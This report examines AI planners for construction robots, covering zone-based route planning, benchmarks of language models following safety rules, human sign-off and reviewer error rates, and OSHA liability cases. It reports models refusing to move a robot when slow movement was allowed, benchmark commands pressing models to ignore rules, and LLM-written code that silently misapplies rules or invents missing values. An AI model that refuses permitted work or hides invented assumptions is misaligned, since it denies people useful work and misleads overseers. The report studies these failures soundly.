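Here d(x) is the distance, in cells, to the nearest blocked cell. The weight w₀ is 3, which raises the cost of cells near walls, and ε is 0.001, which prevents division by zero. In a soft zone, the planner multiplies the cost by 5. A cell three cells from the nearest wall costs about 2 outside a soft zone and about 10 inside one. The robot will take a long detour to avoid a soft zone, but it will walk through if the zone fills the only corridor.

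For a hard zone, the software marks every cell as occupied, as if the zone were a solid wall, so no route can cross it.

Ali Pour and colleagues recorded camera, depth and position data with a four-legged robot on one office floor and three floors of a construction site. They then ran 89 planning trials on those recordings, using different times from four weekly schedules:

| Site | Map error | Trials | Trials with a route | Soft zones avoided, when active | Trials with a route clear of all active zones |
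|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction floor 0 | 0.39 m | 22 | 20 | 0% | 77.3% |
| Construction floor 1 | 0.28 m | 23 | 19 | 78.9% | 65.2% |
| Construction floor 2 | 0.37 m | 23 | 18 | 0% | 65.2% |
| Office | 0.14 m | 21 | 17 | 0% | 23.8% |

None of the 74 routes entered a hard zone, but 22 crossed a soft one, usually because there was no way around it. In the other 15 trials, the start or the destination was inside a hard zone, and the planner correctly reported no route. In nine of those, the robot was inside the zone. Staying there is a poor outcome, since someone may have to walk into the hazard to fetch the robot.

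The researchers also removed parts of the system and gave each version the same 54 requests. Task success in this table depends mainly on whether the system identified the right target:

| Version | Stayed out of hard zones | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 72.2% |
| Without GPT-4o's check | 83.3% | 72.2% |
| Without the drawings | 98.1% | 13.0% |
| Without the schedule | 53.7% | 72.2% |
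| Camera-based scene map alone | 42.6% | 7.4% |

The full system's 100% includes requests that it refused, and it found a route for only 46.3% of requests. Removing the schedule hurt the results much more than removing the language model did. The drawings mattered because the robot could not reliably tell rooms apart by sight. Software that labeled areas from camera images matched the drawings in only one of 30 cases, and a robot that misidentifies a room will apply the wrong restriction.

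In 12 further live runs, a four-legged robot and a humanoid either reached their destination or correctly stayed where they were.

### What zero entries leaves open

No route entered a hard zone because the software marks those zones as walls on the map, and the planner cannot plan a route through a wall. The researchers checked the routes against the same boundaries, so the result shows that the code works as intended. Whether a real robot stays out of a hazard depends on whether the zone is placed and labeled correctly.

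On the construction floors, the drawings and the robot's map disagreed by 0.28 to 0.39 m on average, so some walls will be off by more. A route that passes 0.2 m outside a hard zone on the map could run 0.2 m inside it on the ground, perhaps beside an open edge. The engineers could widen every hard zone by half a meter or more, but that would close some narrow corridors.

Labels are the other risk. To test GPT-4o's check, Ali Pour and colleagues wrote one hazardous and one harmless case for each rule, and labeled all eight zones soft. GPT-4o gave the hazardous cases average scores between 0.92 and 1.00 and the harmless ones 0.00, and it made the same decisions in all eight repetitions. These results are encouraging, but eight clear cases are very few. Any threshold from 0.1 to 0.8 would have produced the same decisions, so the test gives no reason to prefer 0.7 to other values in that range.

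The cases were also easy because the notes described each hazard accurately and the model's instructions included keywords such as "scaffolding". A simple word search might have done as well. A real schedule may have a blank note, or one that a foreman copied from last week. If nobody has entered the activity, the model has no zone to score.

A robot could look for missing hazards itself. In *Autonomous Construction-Site Safety Inspection Using Mobile Robots*, Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) present a system in which one model describes what the robot's camera sees, software retrieves matching OSHA and site rules, a second model judges whether the scene complies, and a language model writes a report. They tested it only in a laboratory with simulated hazards, and they keep a person in the loop. Combining such inspections with CORNAV would make sense, although a false alarm could then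 close a corridor.

Even with perfect labels, CORNAV's zones would not suit the facade panel, because they are whole rooms that open and close on a timetable. A fall zone moves with the load and depends on what each worker inside it is doing.

### Safety code written by a language model

Another shortcut is to have a language model write the safety rules into ordinary code once, and then let that code enforce them. This would avoid the risk that the model fails to apply a rule halfway through a job, but a mistake in the code would affect every lift.

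Uddin (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding the Future?*, measured how often such programs are wrong. Uddin used Gemini 3.1 Pro to write 150 requests for construction safety tools in the voices of a safety manager, a hurried foreman and a worker who leaves out important details. Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote a program for every request, 450 in all. Uddin then used Gemini 3.1 Pro to judge whether each program applied OSHA's rules correctly. Two software developers graded 90 of the programs by hand, and their grades largely matched the model's.

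Of the 450 programs, 384 ran without crashing, and 174 of those (45.3%) applied the safety rules wrongly. Uddin calls these silent failures because the user sees a normal-looking answer. The rate was 35.3% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 41.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.3% for GPT-4o-mini. A typical error would be calculating a scaffold's capacity with a safety factor of two when OSHA requires four.

The models also invented values for missing facts in 64.7% of the programs for the safety manager and 87.3% of those for the worker. If a request for a trench calculator left out the soil type, for example, a program might assume Type A, the most stable of OSHA's soil types, and approve a trench wall that was too steep. But Uddin had instructed the models to insert realistic test values for anything missing, so these percentages partly reflect that instruction and do not show how often a model would invent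 values if it were free to ask.

All three models were small and cheap, and two dated from 2024. Stronger models would very likely make fewer mistakes. The study still gives good reason not to use such code unchecked, because someone who cannot read the program has no easy way to notice a mistake. Uddin recommends letting the language model interpret the request and pass the numbers to safety code that experts have already reviewed.

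### Stated rules and unstated hazards

Benchmarks of robot planners show that much depends on whether anyone has put the rule into words. *SafeMind* (2025) tested seven models on written instructions with pictures of the scene. In some tasks the instruction included a safety rule, such as pouring the oil into a pan no more than two steps after switching on the stove. In others the model had to notice a danger, such as a cat inside the microwave it was about to turn on. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model avoided a violation:

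| Model | Rule stated | Danger visible but unstated |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 58.7% | 19.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 70.3% | 24.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.3% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.6% | 29.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.5% | 20.5% |
| GPT-4o | 89.7% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 90.7% | 23.6% |

In tests of several planning systems that used GPT-4o, rules with time limits were the hardest to follow. A system planning construction work would face many of these rules, such as a requirement to inspect a machine each shift.

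Language models can fail to follow a safety rule even when it is stated. *SPOC* (2026) tested models on longer tasks in which the robot could see only part of its surroundings. With explicit constraints, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 28% for compliance and Qwen 3 30B scored 20%.

In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 1,044 difficult tasks without stating the dangers. They judged the plans with fixed code instead of another language model. Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a workable plan on only 0.4% of the tasks, but its plan was dangerous on more than 28%. GPT-5 did best, with 81.4% of its workable plans safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

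Zhang and colleagues found that a model's rate of safe, successful plans was close to its planning ability multiplied by its ability to avoid danger. Among open models, planning ability grew much more with size than danger avoidance did. Planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while danger avoidance stayed between 38% and 57%. If a new planner completes more jobs, a contractor therefore can't assume that it is also better at avoiding danger.

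Some models can answer questions about a hazard correctly and still fail to act on it. In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), a Gemini 2.5 model answered 92.5% of questions about household hazards correctly, but dealt with the hazards in only 60.1% of cases when it had a task to finish. An employer could easily overestimate the safety of a planner that passes a written safety quiz.

### Simple numerical rules over a long shift

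Bajrami, Elshamouty and Kraus (2026), in *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?*, tested rules much closer to those for a robot working beside people. The rules drew on the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 and required a humanoid to move at no more than 30% of full speed when a person was within 1 m, and to stop when a person was within 0.5 m. Three further rules covered loss of the camera, a low battery and the edge of the workspace. Four models each received 100 commands per session, including some that pressed them to ignore a rule. The sensor readings were simulated, and no real robot moved.

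Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash committed few or no full violations. GPT-4o-mini committed up to 13 in a session. The fourth model, qwen3:8b, was small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card.

The researchers also tried replacing older parts of the conversation with a short summary, which saves money. This reduced less serious faults in all three commercial models, but GPT-4o-mini's violations rose from an average of 3.8 per session to 7.2, even though the safety rules had not changed. An employer who tests a planner before use would therefore need to test it again if the vendor changes how the software stores its history.

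Safe models were not always useful. When the rules allowed slow movement near a person, only Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently slowed the robot to the permitted speed. The other models sometimes refused to move the robot at all. Such a robot would do little work on a busy site, where somebody is nearly always close.

Training can help language models follow safety rules. Fan and colleagues trained models on planning problems with explicit safety constraints, using a formal checker to reward plans that complied. The trained models planned more safely than general models many times their size. Fan and colleagues still propose combining them with a separate checking system when a plan must be guaranteed safe.

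All the general-purpose models named in these benchmarks were at least a year old by December 2026, and newer ones may do considerably better. The tests also provide little evidence of how models would perform on building sites. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that safety tests for robot planners remain concentrated in household simulators. Those simulators don't include hazards such as a 120 kg panel hanging over a walkway.

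### Which rules need a fixed check

A newer model might well score 100% on every test described here, but that would not make it as dependable as a protective stop. A vendor relying on testing alone would need about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a model stayed within the stop's limit of one such failure per million hours. A thousand robots running day and night would take about four months to log those hours, and the vendor might have to start again after updating the model.

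There is little reason to risk relying on a language model to enforce rules with clear numbers or a fixed order. Bajrami and colleagues point out that a simple monitor can enforce a distance or battery limit without one. Such a monitor can also enforce power-line clearances, marked exclusion zones and the requirement for a supervisor's approval before a lift. A language model can find these rules and draft the settings, but an expert should check the settings and ordinary code should enforce them.

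A language model is more useful where the rule depends on meaning. It can identify from a note about loose formwork that a soft zone should be hard, or choose a quieter route among several that the fixed checks already allow. It can reasonably apply such rules alone when its mistakes can only add caution. In CORNAV's check, for example, GPT-4o can close zones but cannot open them. If it closes too many, the contractor loses time and may have to correct the settings, but the decision itself puts nobody in danger. The model will still miss some hazards, so the site needs its usual inspections.

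Decisions that relax a rule need more safeguards, because a mistake lets the robot make a lift that the general rule would have stopped. If a model concludes that an exception applies because a worker under the panel is still "guiding" it, the model can collect the supporting evidence, but the lift should stay blocked until a responsible person approves the exception.

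## Whether human sign-off prevents accidents

When nobody fully trusts a robot's planner, the usual remedy is to require a named person to sign off on a hazardous step before the robot may start it. US safety law has long required similar approvals for cranes, confined spaces and machine repairs, and it specifies fairly exactly who may give them and when they end. But OSHA wrote those rules for hazards that a person can inspect in person. A robot's plan is harder to check, and the planner may produce hundreds of plans before it produces a bad one.

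### The approvals that safety law already requires

Many construction rules leave decisions to a competent person, whom OSHA's *Competent Person* defines as someone who can identify existing and predictable hazards and has authority to correct them promptly. A confined-space rule reproduced by the Vermont Department of Labor defines a qualified person as someone who has shown an ability to solve problems in the relevant work, through a degree, a certificate or long experience. In a letter about excavation, OSHA (1992) explained that a qualified engineer might have more technical expertise but lack the skill to recognize hazards or the authority to correct them. Similarly, a robotics engineer who understands the robot's planner could be qualified but have no authority to stop a lift.

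Some crane jobs call for both a competent person and a qualified person. Under OSHA's *Assembly/Disassembly*, whoever directs the assembly of a crane must be both competent and qualified, or be a competent person with qualified assistants. Oregon OSHA tells its inspectors to ask who the director is and verify that they are on site. FindLaw's *Multiple-crane/derrick lifts* reproduces a similar rule for lifts that use more than one crane, under which a qualified person develops the plan and a lift director reviews it with all the workers involved. The facade panel needs only one machine, so the multiple-crane rule would not require a lift director.

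The closest legal model for signing off on a robot's plan is the entry permit for a dangerous confined space, such as a tank that may contain toxic gas. Under OSHA's *Permitting process* (2015), the employer records its precautions on the permit, and an entry supervisor signs it before anyone goes in. The permit lasts no longer than the task. If a condition arises that the permit does not allow, the supervisor must end the entry and suspend or cancel the permit. Workers who enter may watch the air tests and demand a new evaluation if they have reason to think the first was inadequate.

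Lockout lets the workers in danger decide when a machine can restart. Under OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* (2019), the workers who service a machine apply their own locks, and normally only the worker who applied a lock may remove it. In a group, each worker adds a personal lock to a shared device, so nobody can restart the machine just because one person believes the job is finished. Where a lock is impossible, the employer may use a warning tag, but OSHA requires workers to be trained that tags "may evoke a false sense of security". An approval button on a tablet is closer to a tag than to a lock, unless it controls a safety-rated function that physically prevents the lift.

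For cranes, OSHA makes it much easier to stop work than to start it. The operator must obey a stop signal from anyone, and the signal rules in OSHA (2012) require anyone who becomes aware of a safety problem to give one. OSHA (2010) explained that if an operator refuses to lift a load, it cannot move until a qualified person finds that there is no hazard or that corrective action has removed it. OSHA's *Operation* also forbids substituting safety devices for the operator's professional judgment.

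| Role | Must know | Must check | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent person | The hazards of the work and the standards that apply | The site or equipment, as each rule specifies | Any hazard within their authority, by correcting it |
| Qualified person | The technical subject | The problem at hand, such as a load the operator has refused | Nothing by title alone, though a refused load waits for their decision |
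| Crane assembly director | The assembly procedures | Ground, wind and loads; whether the crew understands its tasks and the places to avoid | The assembly, as a competent person |
| Lift director | The plan for the lift | The plan, in a meeting with all the workers | The lift, as a competent person |
| Entry supervisor | The hazards of the space and the signs of exposure | Tests, equipment and rescue services | The entry, by canceling the permit |
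| Attendant outside the space | The same hazards and how they affect behavior | Who is inside, and conditions inside and out | The entry, by ordering everyone out |
| Worker with a lock | The machine's energy and how to control it | That the machine is isolated | The machine, until the worker removes the lock |
| Crane operator | The crane and its load chart | The load's weight, and that people are clear before the engine starts | Any lift that raises a safety concern |

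### An approval step for a planner

These rules can supply most of the design for a planner's approval step:

| Part of the design | For a lifting robot | Legal model |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that wait | A lift near people, the use of an exception, a restart after a safety stop, the first lift after a software update | The entry supervisor's signature |
| What the approver sees | The load, route and fall zone; who is nearby and what they are doing; every fact the software assumed or could not confirm | The permit's list of hazards, acceptable conditions and test results |
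| When approval expires | When the load lands, when the approver's shift ends, or after 15 minutes if the lift has not begun | The limit on a permit's duration |
| What cancels it | Someone enters the fall zone, unclips a harness or changes task; the wind passes a limit; the planner changes the route | The duty to cancel a permit when conditions change |
| Who can stop the robot | Anyone, while only the approver can restart it | The crane stop signal |

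Only a few of a robot's steps should require human sign-off. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a paper on software built around AI agents, warns that reviewers do worse when approval requests become too frequent or rushed. It describes checkpoints that designers fix in advance and requests that the software makes when it is uncertain. A lifting robot needs both, because its planner will not request approval over a hazard it has failed to detect.

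The software has to record which facts each approval depended on to cancel approvals reliably. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a system that reuses a completed review only while the evidence behind it stays the same. The system also asks the user about any unresolved choice with serious consequences before starting work that depends on the answer.

For the facade panel, the approver would be a competent and qualified supervisor on site. The screen would show the panel's weight and the source of that figure, the route, the distance to the power line and the two workers at the opening. It would list the anchors' strength and the rigger's qualification as facts for the supervisor to confirm. Each worker at the opening would also have a personal release, like a lock on a shared lockbox, and the robot could not lift the panel until both workers had given their release. If one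 of them unclipped while the panel was in the air, the robot would move the panel to a holding position that the supervisor had already approved.

The workers could also tell the planner when a step is finished. In *Programming and execution of skill-based human-robot-crane collaborative tasks* (2026), an overhead crane and a light robot arm brought a mock-up load into place. A person then followed the system's instructions on which screw belonged in which hole and reported success on a screen. Workers could use a similar report to tell the facade robot that they have attached the panel and that their fall-zone exception has ended.

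### How often reviewers catch mistakes

An approval prevents an accident only if the approver notices that the plan is wrong. The best recent measurements come from people checking AI agents' work on computers. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that most research on AI oversight is either conceptual or uses artificial checking tasks, so these measurements are only a rough guide to how well people would catch errors on a building site.

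*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with 12 people each. Participants reviewed the work of an agent that researched questions on the web, such as whether a family would save money with annual aquarium passes. In the second study, they recognized 39% of the wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a text summary linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the ranking is tentative. People who missed an error often said the agent's process looked reasonable. A supervisor could similarly approve a plan for a lift because its steps are in a sensible order, and miss that the fall zone is in the wrong place.

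The researchers then built a fuller display around the checklist and compared it with the agent's ordinary log. Accuracy was 77% with the new display and 73% with the log, not a meaningful difference in so small a study. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each. When they missed an error, they were more confident with the new display (4.8 out of 7) than with the log (3.6). The new display showed a requirement as met whenever the agent's record did, even if the record was wrong. A planner's screen would have the same flaw if it displayed "fall zone clear" using only the planner's own data.

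Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's program contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. Participants were told that those checks covered only basic functions. They corrected the defect in 28 of 71 cases (39%). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A supervisor asked to approve a robot's plan that had passed every fixed check would be in much the same position.

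Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers 57%, while experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into the repair. Heart and breathing measurements did not differ between the two groups of tasks, so a smartwatch is unlikely to show an employer that an approver has stopped paying attention.

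Suppose the planner produces one dangerous plan in every 10,000 lifts, and an approver catches 13 of every 24 dangerous plans. At 20 lifts an hour, a dangerous plan would get through about every 1,100 hours, instead of every 500 hours without the approver. That improvement is worthwhile, but 1,100 hours is far short of the million hours that engineers require between dangerous failures of a typical protective stop.

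### When the planner is nearly always right

A real approver would probably do worse than these detection rates, because dangerous plans would be so rare. In each of the experiments that produced the rates, at least half of the agents' initial results were wrong. But an approver who reviews forty lifts a day would see one dangerous plan in about 250 working days.

People check less carefully when a system is usually right, an effect called automation complacency. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) summarizes research by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that the effect occurs in experts as well as novices and resists training. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) reviews evidence that more automation improves routine performance but makes people worse at monitoring for failures and reacting to them. A better planner can still make the site safer overall if its errors fall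 faster than the approver's attention does, but human approval then accounts for less of that safety.

Dissanayake and colleagues found that a visible failure can restore attention, though not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed its checks. When one correct task came between the failure and the hidden defect, they fixed only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second half, after seeing their earlier results. Practice may explain some of that gain.

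An employer could therefore occasionally plant a plan with a known error among the real ones and tell approvers what they missed. The robot would have to be unable to carry out the planted plans, even if someone approved them. The planted plans would keep approvers from seeing an error only once a year. They would also let the employer measure how often its own approvers catch errors, which no study of programmers can do.

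### One supervisor for several robots

A contractor saves less labor if every robot needs its own supervisor, so many contractors will want one person to supervise several robots. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey, cites a finding by Wong and Seet that supervising more robots increases a person's workload and can reduce their awareness of what is happening.

An operator's average workload can make supervising several robots look easier than it is. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a single robot needed help while practicing tasks with objects such as a test tube and a brush, and estimated that ten such robots would occupy one operator for 8.5% to 30.8% of the time, depending on the task. The paper notes that this average does not limit how many alerts can arrive at once. At the top of that range, if the robots needed help at random, two or more would need it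 at the same time for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. A robot holding a panel over a walkway may not be able to wait for help as one holding a brush can. Alerts on a building site would also tend to coincide, since one gust of wind affects every lift.

Better displays help with part of the problem. *HORUS* (2025) tested a mixed-reality display for managing teams of mobile robots. People who used it sent the robots to different areas, while people with only remote controls often attended to one robot at a time. Overall workload was almost the same, at 2.43 and 2.48 on a five-point scale, so the display improved coordination without freeing much attention.

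Contractors also can't use a planner's accuracy alone to work out how much supervision it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

Regulators could copy a sensible limit from the confined-space rule, which lets one attendant cover several spaces only if that person can perform every duty effectively for each. For lifting robots, including those with the EU's remote supervisory function, this might mean allowing each supervisor only one suspended load near people at a time, while the other robots wait or work behind fences.

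### A crane with a professional operator in charge

*Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates* (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026) describes a test of AI planning on a full-sized mobile crane. The software planned the routes, and the crane carried 2,400 kg concrete blocks from its flatbed to a retaining wall, taking about four minutes per block. Professional operators monitored the crane and could intervene at any time.

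The crane placed the blocks successfully in about 29 of 35 trials. In the others, the blocks ended up 1 to 3 cm out of place. The researchers consider this error acceptable and say a person could correct it by helping to position the block. That would bring someone close to a 2,400 kg load, so the correction would need its own approval.

The crane also paused when people came too close. A vision model raised a warning whenever it detected a person, and ChatGPT 5 then judged from the image whether that person was inside the construction area. The crane paused 2 to 3 seconds after someone appeared there. A person walking at the standard speed of 1.6 m per second covers 3.2 to 4.8 m in that time, so the pause could not replace a barricade or a protective stop.

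The design relies heavily on the operator in two ways. ChatGPT 5 could override the vision model's warning, so an error could let the lift continue with someone in danger. The crane also resumed once the software no longer detected anyone in the area, like the driverless forklift in the fatal 2015 accident in Washington State. Requiring the operator to approve each restart would be safer. Xiao and colleagues do not report how often the operators intervened or whether they would have noticed a person the software had missed. The trials therefore show that the crane can work under supervision, but they do not measure how much safety the supervision adds.

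Approving a lift's plan and watching the lift also catch different problems. An approver can see beforehand that the route crosses a walkway, but only someone watching can respond if an electrician walks in halfway through. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone and must also assess what agents do as they run. Crane lifts are slow enough to allow both, since a one-minute approval would make a four-minute lift only a quarter longer. The person watching also needs skill. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) notes that operators can greatly improve a robot's work but can also introduce errors and interruptions.

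### Whether sign-off only moves the blame

Xiao and colleagues list among their safeguards that key decisions remain "attributable to human operators". Attributing a decision to an operator does not prevent an accident, and critics suspect that attribution is often the main purpose of sign-off. The employer gains the planner's speed, while a supervisor with a waiting crew gets thirty seconds to approve a plan they cannot independently check. If an accident follows, the supervisor's approval is on record. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues use the phrase "illusion of accountability" for the effect of giving people a list of an agent's steps to review, and the detection rates in their experiments support the criticism.

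Defenders reply that sign-off works when the approver has enough time, the right knowledge and real power to refuse. Existing rules are meant to secure these conditions. Attendants at confined spaces may not take on duties that interfere with protecting the people inside, and crane operators may refuse a load without first persuading a supervisor. Lockout is probably the best example, because the worker who could lose a hand applies the lock, does a simple check that the machine is de-energized, and keeps control of the lock until the job is done.

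The reply is convincing when the approver can check a fact in person, such as whether a harness is attached or a barricade is closed. It is much weaker when the approver has to judge an entire plan from the planner's own data, because even skilled reviewers in the programming study missed more than 40% of the hidden defects. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends involving people where they can contribute competently. On a building site, that would mean asking the supervisor to confirm particular facts and leaving clearances and sequences to fixed checks.

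None of these experiments tested the power to refuse, which may be the hardest condition to meet. A supervisor can have the legal right to reject a lift and still approve it because the crew is two hours behind. If the employer's records show that a supervisor has approved thousands of lifts and never refused one, either the plans were all good or refusal was never a real option. Planting errors in some plans would help the employer find out which.

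## Who is liable when a robot's plan breaks a safety rule

Suppose the facade robot's planner chooses a shortcut, and the robot carries the panel over a mason who works for another contractor. A sling slips, and the panel breaks the mason's shoulder and crushes the foot of a rigger who works for the robot's owner. The planner's log shows that the route broke OSHA's fall-zone rule. OSHA can penalize employers for the violation, workers' compensation pays both workers something, and a civil court may order another company to pay more. The best guides to the likely outcome are cases about conventional robots and other machines that followed fixed programs.

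### What OSHA has to prove

To uphold a citation for breaking a specific standard, OSHA must show that:

1. the standard applied to the work;
2. the employer did not meet it;
3. employees were exposed to the hazard;
4. the employer knew of the hazardous condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence.

This is easier to prove than a general duty case because the standard already identifies the hazard and the remedy. The crane rules apply to the facade robot because it lifts with a hook, and the log and the site plan show where the panel went. The D.C. Circuit (2023) tested exposure by asking whether employees had access to the conditions that violated the standard. The mason plainly did, so OSHA could have cited the lift even if the sling had held. The dispute would be about the employer's knowledge of the violation.

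### Whether the planner's logs prove knowledge

A recent appeal shows how specific the proof of an employer's knowledge must be. A rewinding machine at an Ohio toilet-paper factory often jammed, and company policy barred two employees from going inside together to move its rollers under power. In 2022 two workers did so anyway. One pressed the reverse button, and the machine started without an alarm and badly injured the other's hand. The Sixth Circuit set aside two citation items in *Sofidel America v. OSHRC* (Judge Kethledge, 2026). Managers had testified that the machine kept some power during unjamming, and one thought lockout did not apply. But none of the testimony the lower judge had cited showed that they knew about the two-person practice.

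By that standard, a log showing only that the robot made forty lifts would prove very little. OSHA would need entries showing that a load passed over an occupied area, and evidence that a manager read them or should have. Courts can sometimes attribute a supervisor's knowledge to the employer, but perhaps nobody has opened the log. If the planner had sent loads over people 14 times that month and marked each one, a diligent employer would have looked. The employer would have a good defense if the planner first did this on the morning of the accident, after an overnight update that the employer had tested.

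Keeping fewer logs would be a poor way for employers to limit their liability, because they are responsible for what they could have found out as well as what they knew, and regular log reviews are good evidence of diligence. An employer is in the worst position if it receives warnings and silences them. In *Secretary of Labor v. Donghee Alabama, LLC*, a maintenance manager at a gas-tank factory had disabled a machine's laser safety scanner because its false alarms slowed production. The next maintenance manager knew and left it off. Judge Calhoun upheld a willful violation and a penalty of $112,515. If a crew switched off a planner's rule-checker to save time, OSHA would have much the same evidence.

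At the same factory, a production manager wanted to stand inside the cage of a moving machine to watch it work. On the company's form, he had to state how he would control the hazard. He wrote "communication", which in practice meant posting a colleague at the emergency stop. The safety manager signed the form, and the machine broke the production manager's foot. A signed approval like that makes it very hard for the employer to claim it didn't know about the hazard.

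### Whether a machine can commit misconduct

Employers often answer a citation by blaming a worker. To use the defense of unpreventable employee misconduct, an employer has to prove that it had a rule against the conduct, taught the rule, looked for violations and enforced the rule when it found them. In the D.C. Circuit's *CBI Services, Inc. v. Secretary of Labor* (2002), a company failed to establish this defense against a citation for willfully violating the old crane standard.

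The employee misconduct defense does not fit a planner, because a planner is not an employee. The robot's owner could argue by analogy that it gave the planner the fall-zone rule, tested it, reviewed its logs and would have shut it down after a violation. A judge would more naturally treat those facts as evidence that the owner could not have known about the shortcut. That would help the owner more, because OSHA has to prove the employer's knowledge, while the employer has to prove misconduct.

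The defense still applies when a person breaks a rule. If the mason had ducked under a barricade despite good training and steady enforcement, the masonry contractor could use it. The owner would have a harder time using it if the robot's own supervisor approved the lift without looking at the route, because a supervisor's failure to follow a rule suggests that the company doesn't enforce it.

### Sites with several employers

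Under a policy from 1999, OSHA can cite more than one employer for the same violation, depending on what each had to do with it:

| Role | In the example | When OSHA may cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Creating employer | The robot's owner | It caused the violation, even if only another firm's workers were in danger |
| Exposing employer | The masonry contractor | It knew or should have known of the danger and did not take the steps open to it, such as moving its crew |
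| Controlling employer | The general contractor | It did not take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations on the site |
| Correcting employer | A firm responsible for maintaining the barricade | It did not take reasonable care to find and fix the problem |

The masonry contractor may still be liable even though it can't redirect the robot. FindLaw reproduces a case in which a pressurized pipe burst at an oil well and struck workers. Their employer, TCP Specialists, had neither supplied the pipe nor directed the operation. An administrative law judge still upheld a citation because the company could have used a buffer zone to keep its workers farther back, and TCP appealed. Staffing agencies can also be responsible for workers they send elsewhere. After a robot killed a worker at the Ajin USA auto-parts factory in Alabama, the Department of Labor (2016) announced citations against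 the factory and two staffing agencies.

The table omits the planner's vendor, which wrote the software that chose the route. The vendor has no workers or authority on the site, so OSHA would struggle to cite it in any role. The policy also helps less under the general duty clause, which covers only an employer's own workers. If the robot had used a suction gripper and the crane rules did not apply, its owner might escape a citation for endangering the mason.

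### What a violation costs

The maximum penalty is $16,550 for a serious violation and $165,514 for a willful or repeated one. These 2025 amounts still apply in 2026 because the law ties each year's increase to an October inflation figure, which the government did not produce in 2025 due to a shutdown (Gilmore, 2026, *2026 OSHA Civil Penalties Update*). An employer that misses the deadline to correct a violation can owe another $16,550 a day, generally for up to 30 days.

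Few employers pay the maximum for a serious violation. OSHA bases the starting penalty on how severe the likely injury is and how probable it is. A load over a crew could kill someone, but if OSHA judged an accident unlikely, the starting penalty would be $11,823. A contractor with 25 or fewer employees can get a 70% reduction for its size, which leaves about $3,550 before any other reduction. Until July 2025, only firms with ten or fewer employees could get the largest size reduction.

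Shared planning software could make penalties for repeated violations more common. If a contractor runs the same planner on ten sites, one routing flaw can produce the same violation on all of them. Once the first citation has become final, OSHA can treat a substantially similar violation at another site as repeated, which carries a maximum penalty ten times as high. The contractor would have a strong reason to correct the planner across its whole fleet after the first citation.

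OSHA can also cite each instance of a violation separately, as it did at Ajin. In June 2016, 20-year-old Regina Elsea went into a robot cell with three co-workers to clear a sensor fault. A robot restarted and crushed her. OSHA eventually alleged 51 violations, 48 of them willful, and proposed penalties of $2,515,737. An administrative law judge upheld most of the alleged violations in February 2023. Business Insurance's *Auto parts maker must pay more than $1M in worker’s death* (2023) puts the total penalty at $1,072,498, but the Department of Labor's *Administrative law judge affirms citations; Alabama automotive parts supplier to pay $1.3M* (2023) puts it at more than $1.3 million.

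### Ten years without a final decision

The Department of Labor announced that Ajin would pay, but later that month the review commission (OSHRC) agreed to hear the case. In its notice to the parties, *Secretary of Labor v. Joon, LLC, d/b/a Ajin USA*, the commission asks whether eight of the violations were willful and whether the judge should have relied on Ajin's plea agreement in a separate criminal case.

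The commission has been unable to answer. It needs two members to decide a case, and it had none for about six months in 2025. According to the National Law Review, a new member who joined that October could send cases for review but could not decide them alone. OSHRC's *Commissioners’ Monthly Docket Report at Close of Business on May 31, 2026* (2026) still listed Ajin, and the commission closed no cases in June or July, more than ten years after Elsea's death.

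Delay weakens the penalty because employers don't have to pay the fine or correct the hazard while a case is under review (Investigate Midwest, *Federal worker safety commission has zero members as backlog grows*, 2025). The earlier stage, before an administrative law judge, has also slowed, from under 18 months in 2015 to more than two years. If a company can earn 5% a year on its money, paying a $1 million fine ten years late is equivalent to paying about $614,000 today.

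Settlements are much faster. OSHA inspected the Fuyao car-glass factory in Ohio in January 2026, after an employee lost a finger while replacing a furnace heating element. By early December the company had agreed to pay $399,999, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Fuyao Agrees to Safety Overhaul After Worker Amputation* (2026). The article doesn't mention a robot, but several of the hazards, including poor guarding and lockout, are also common around robots.

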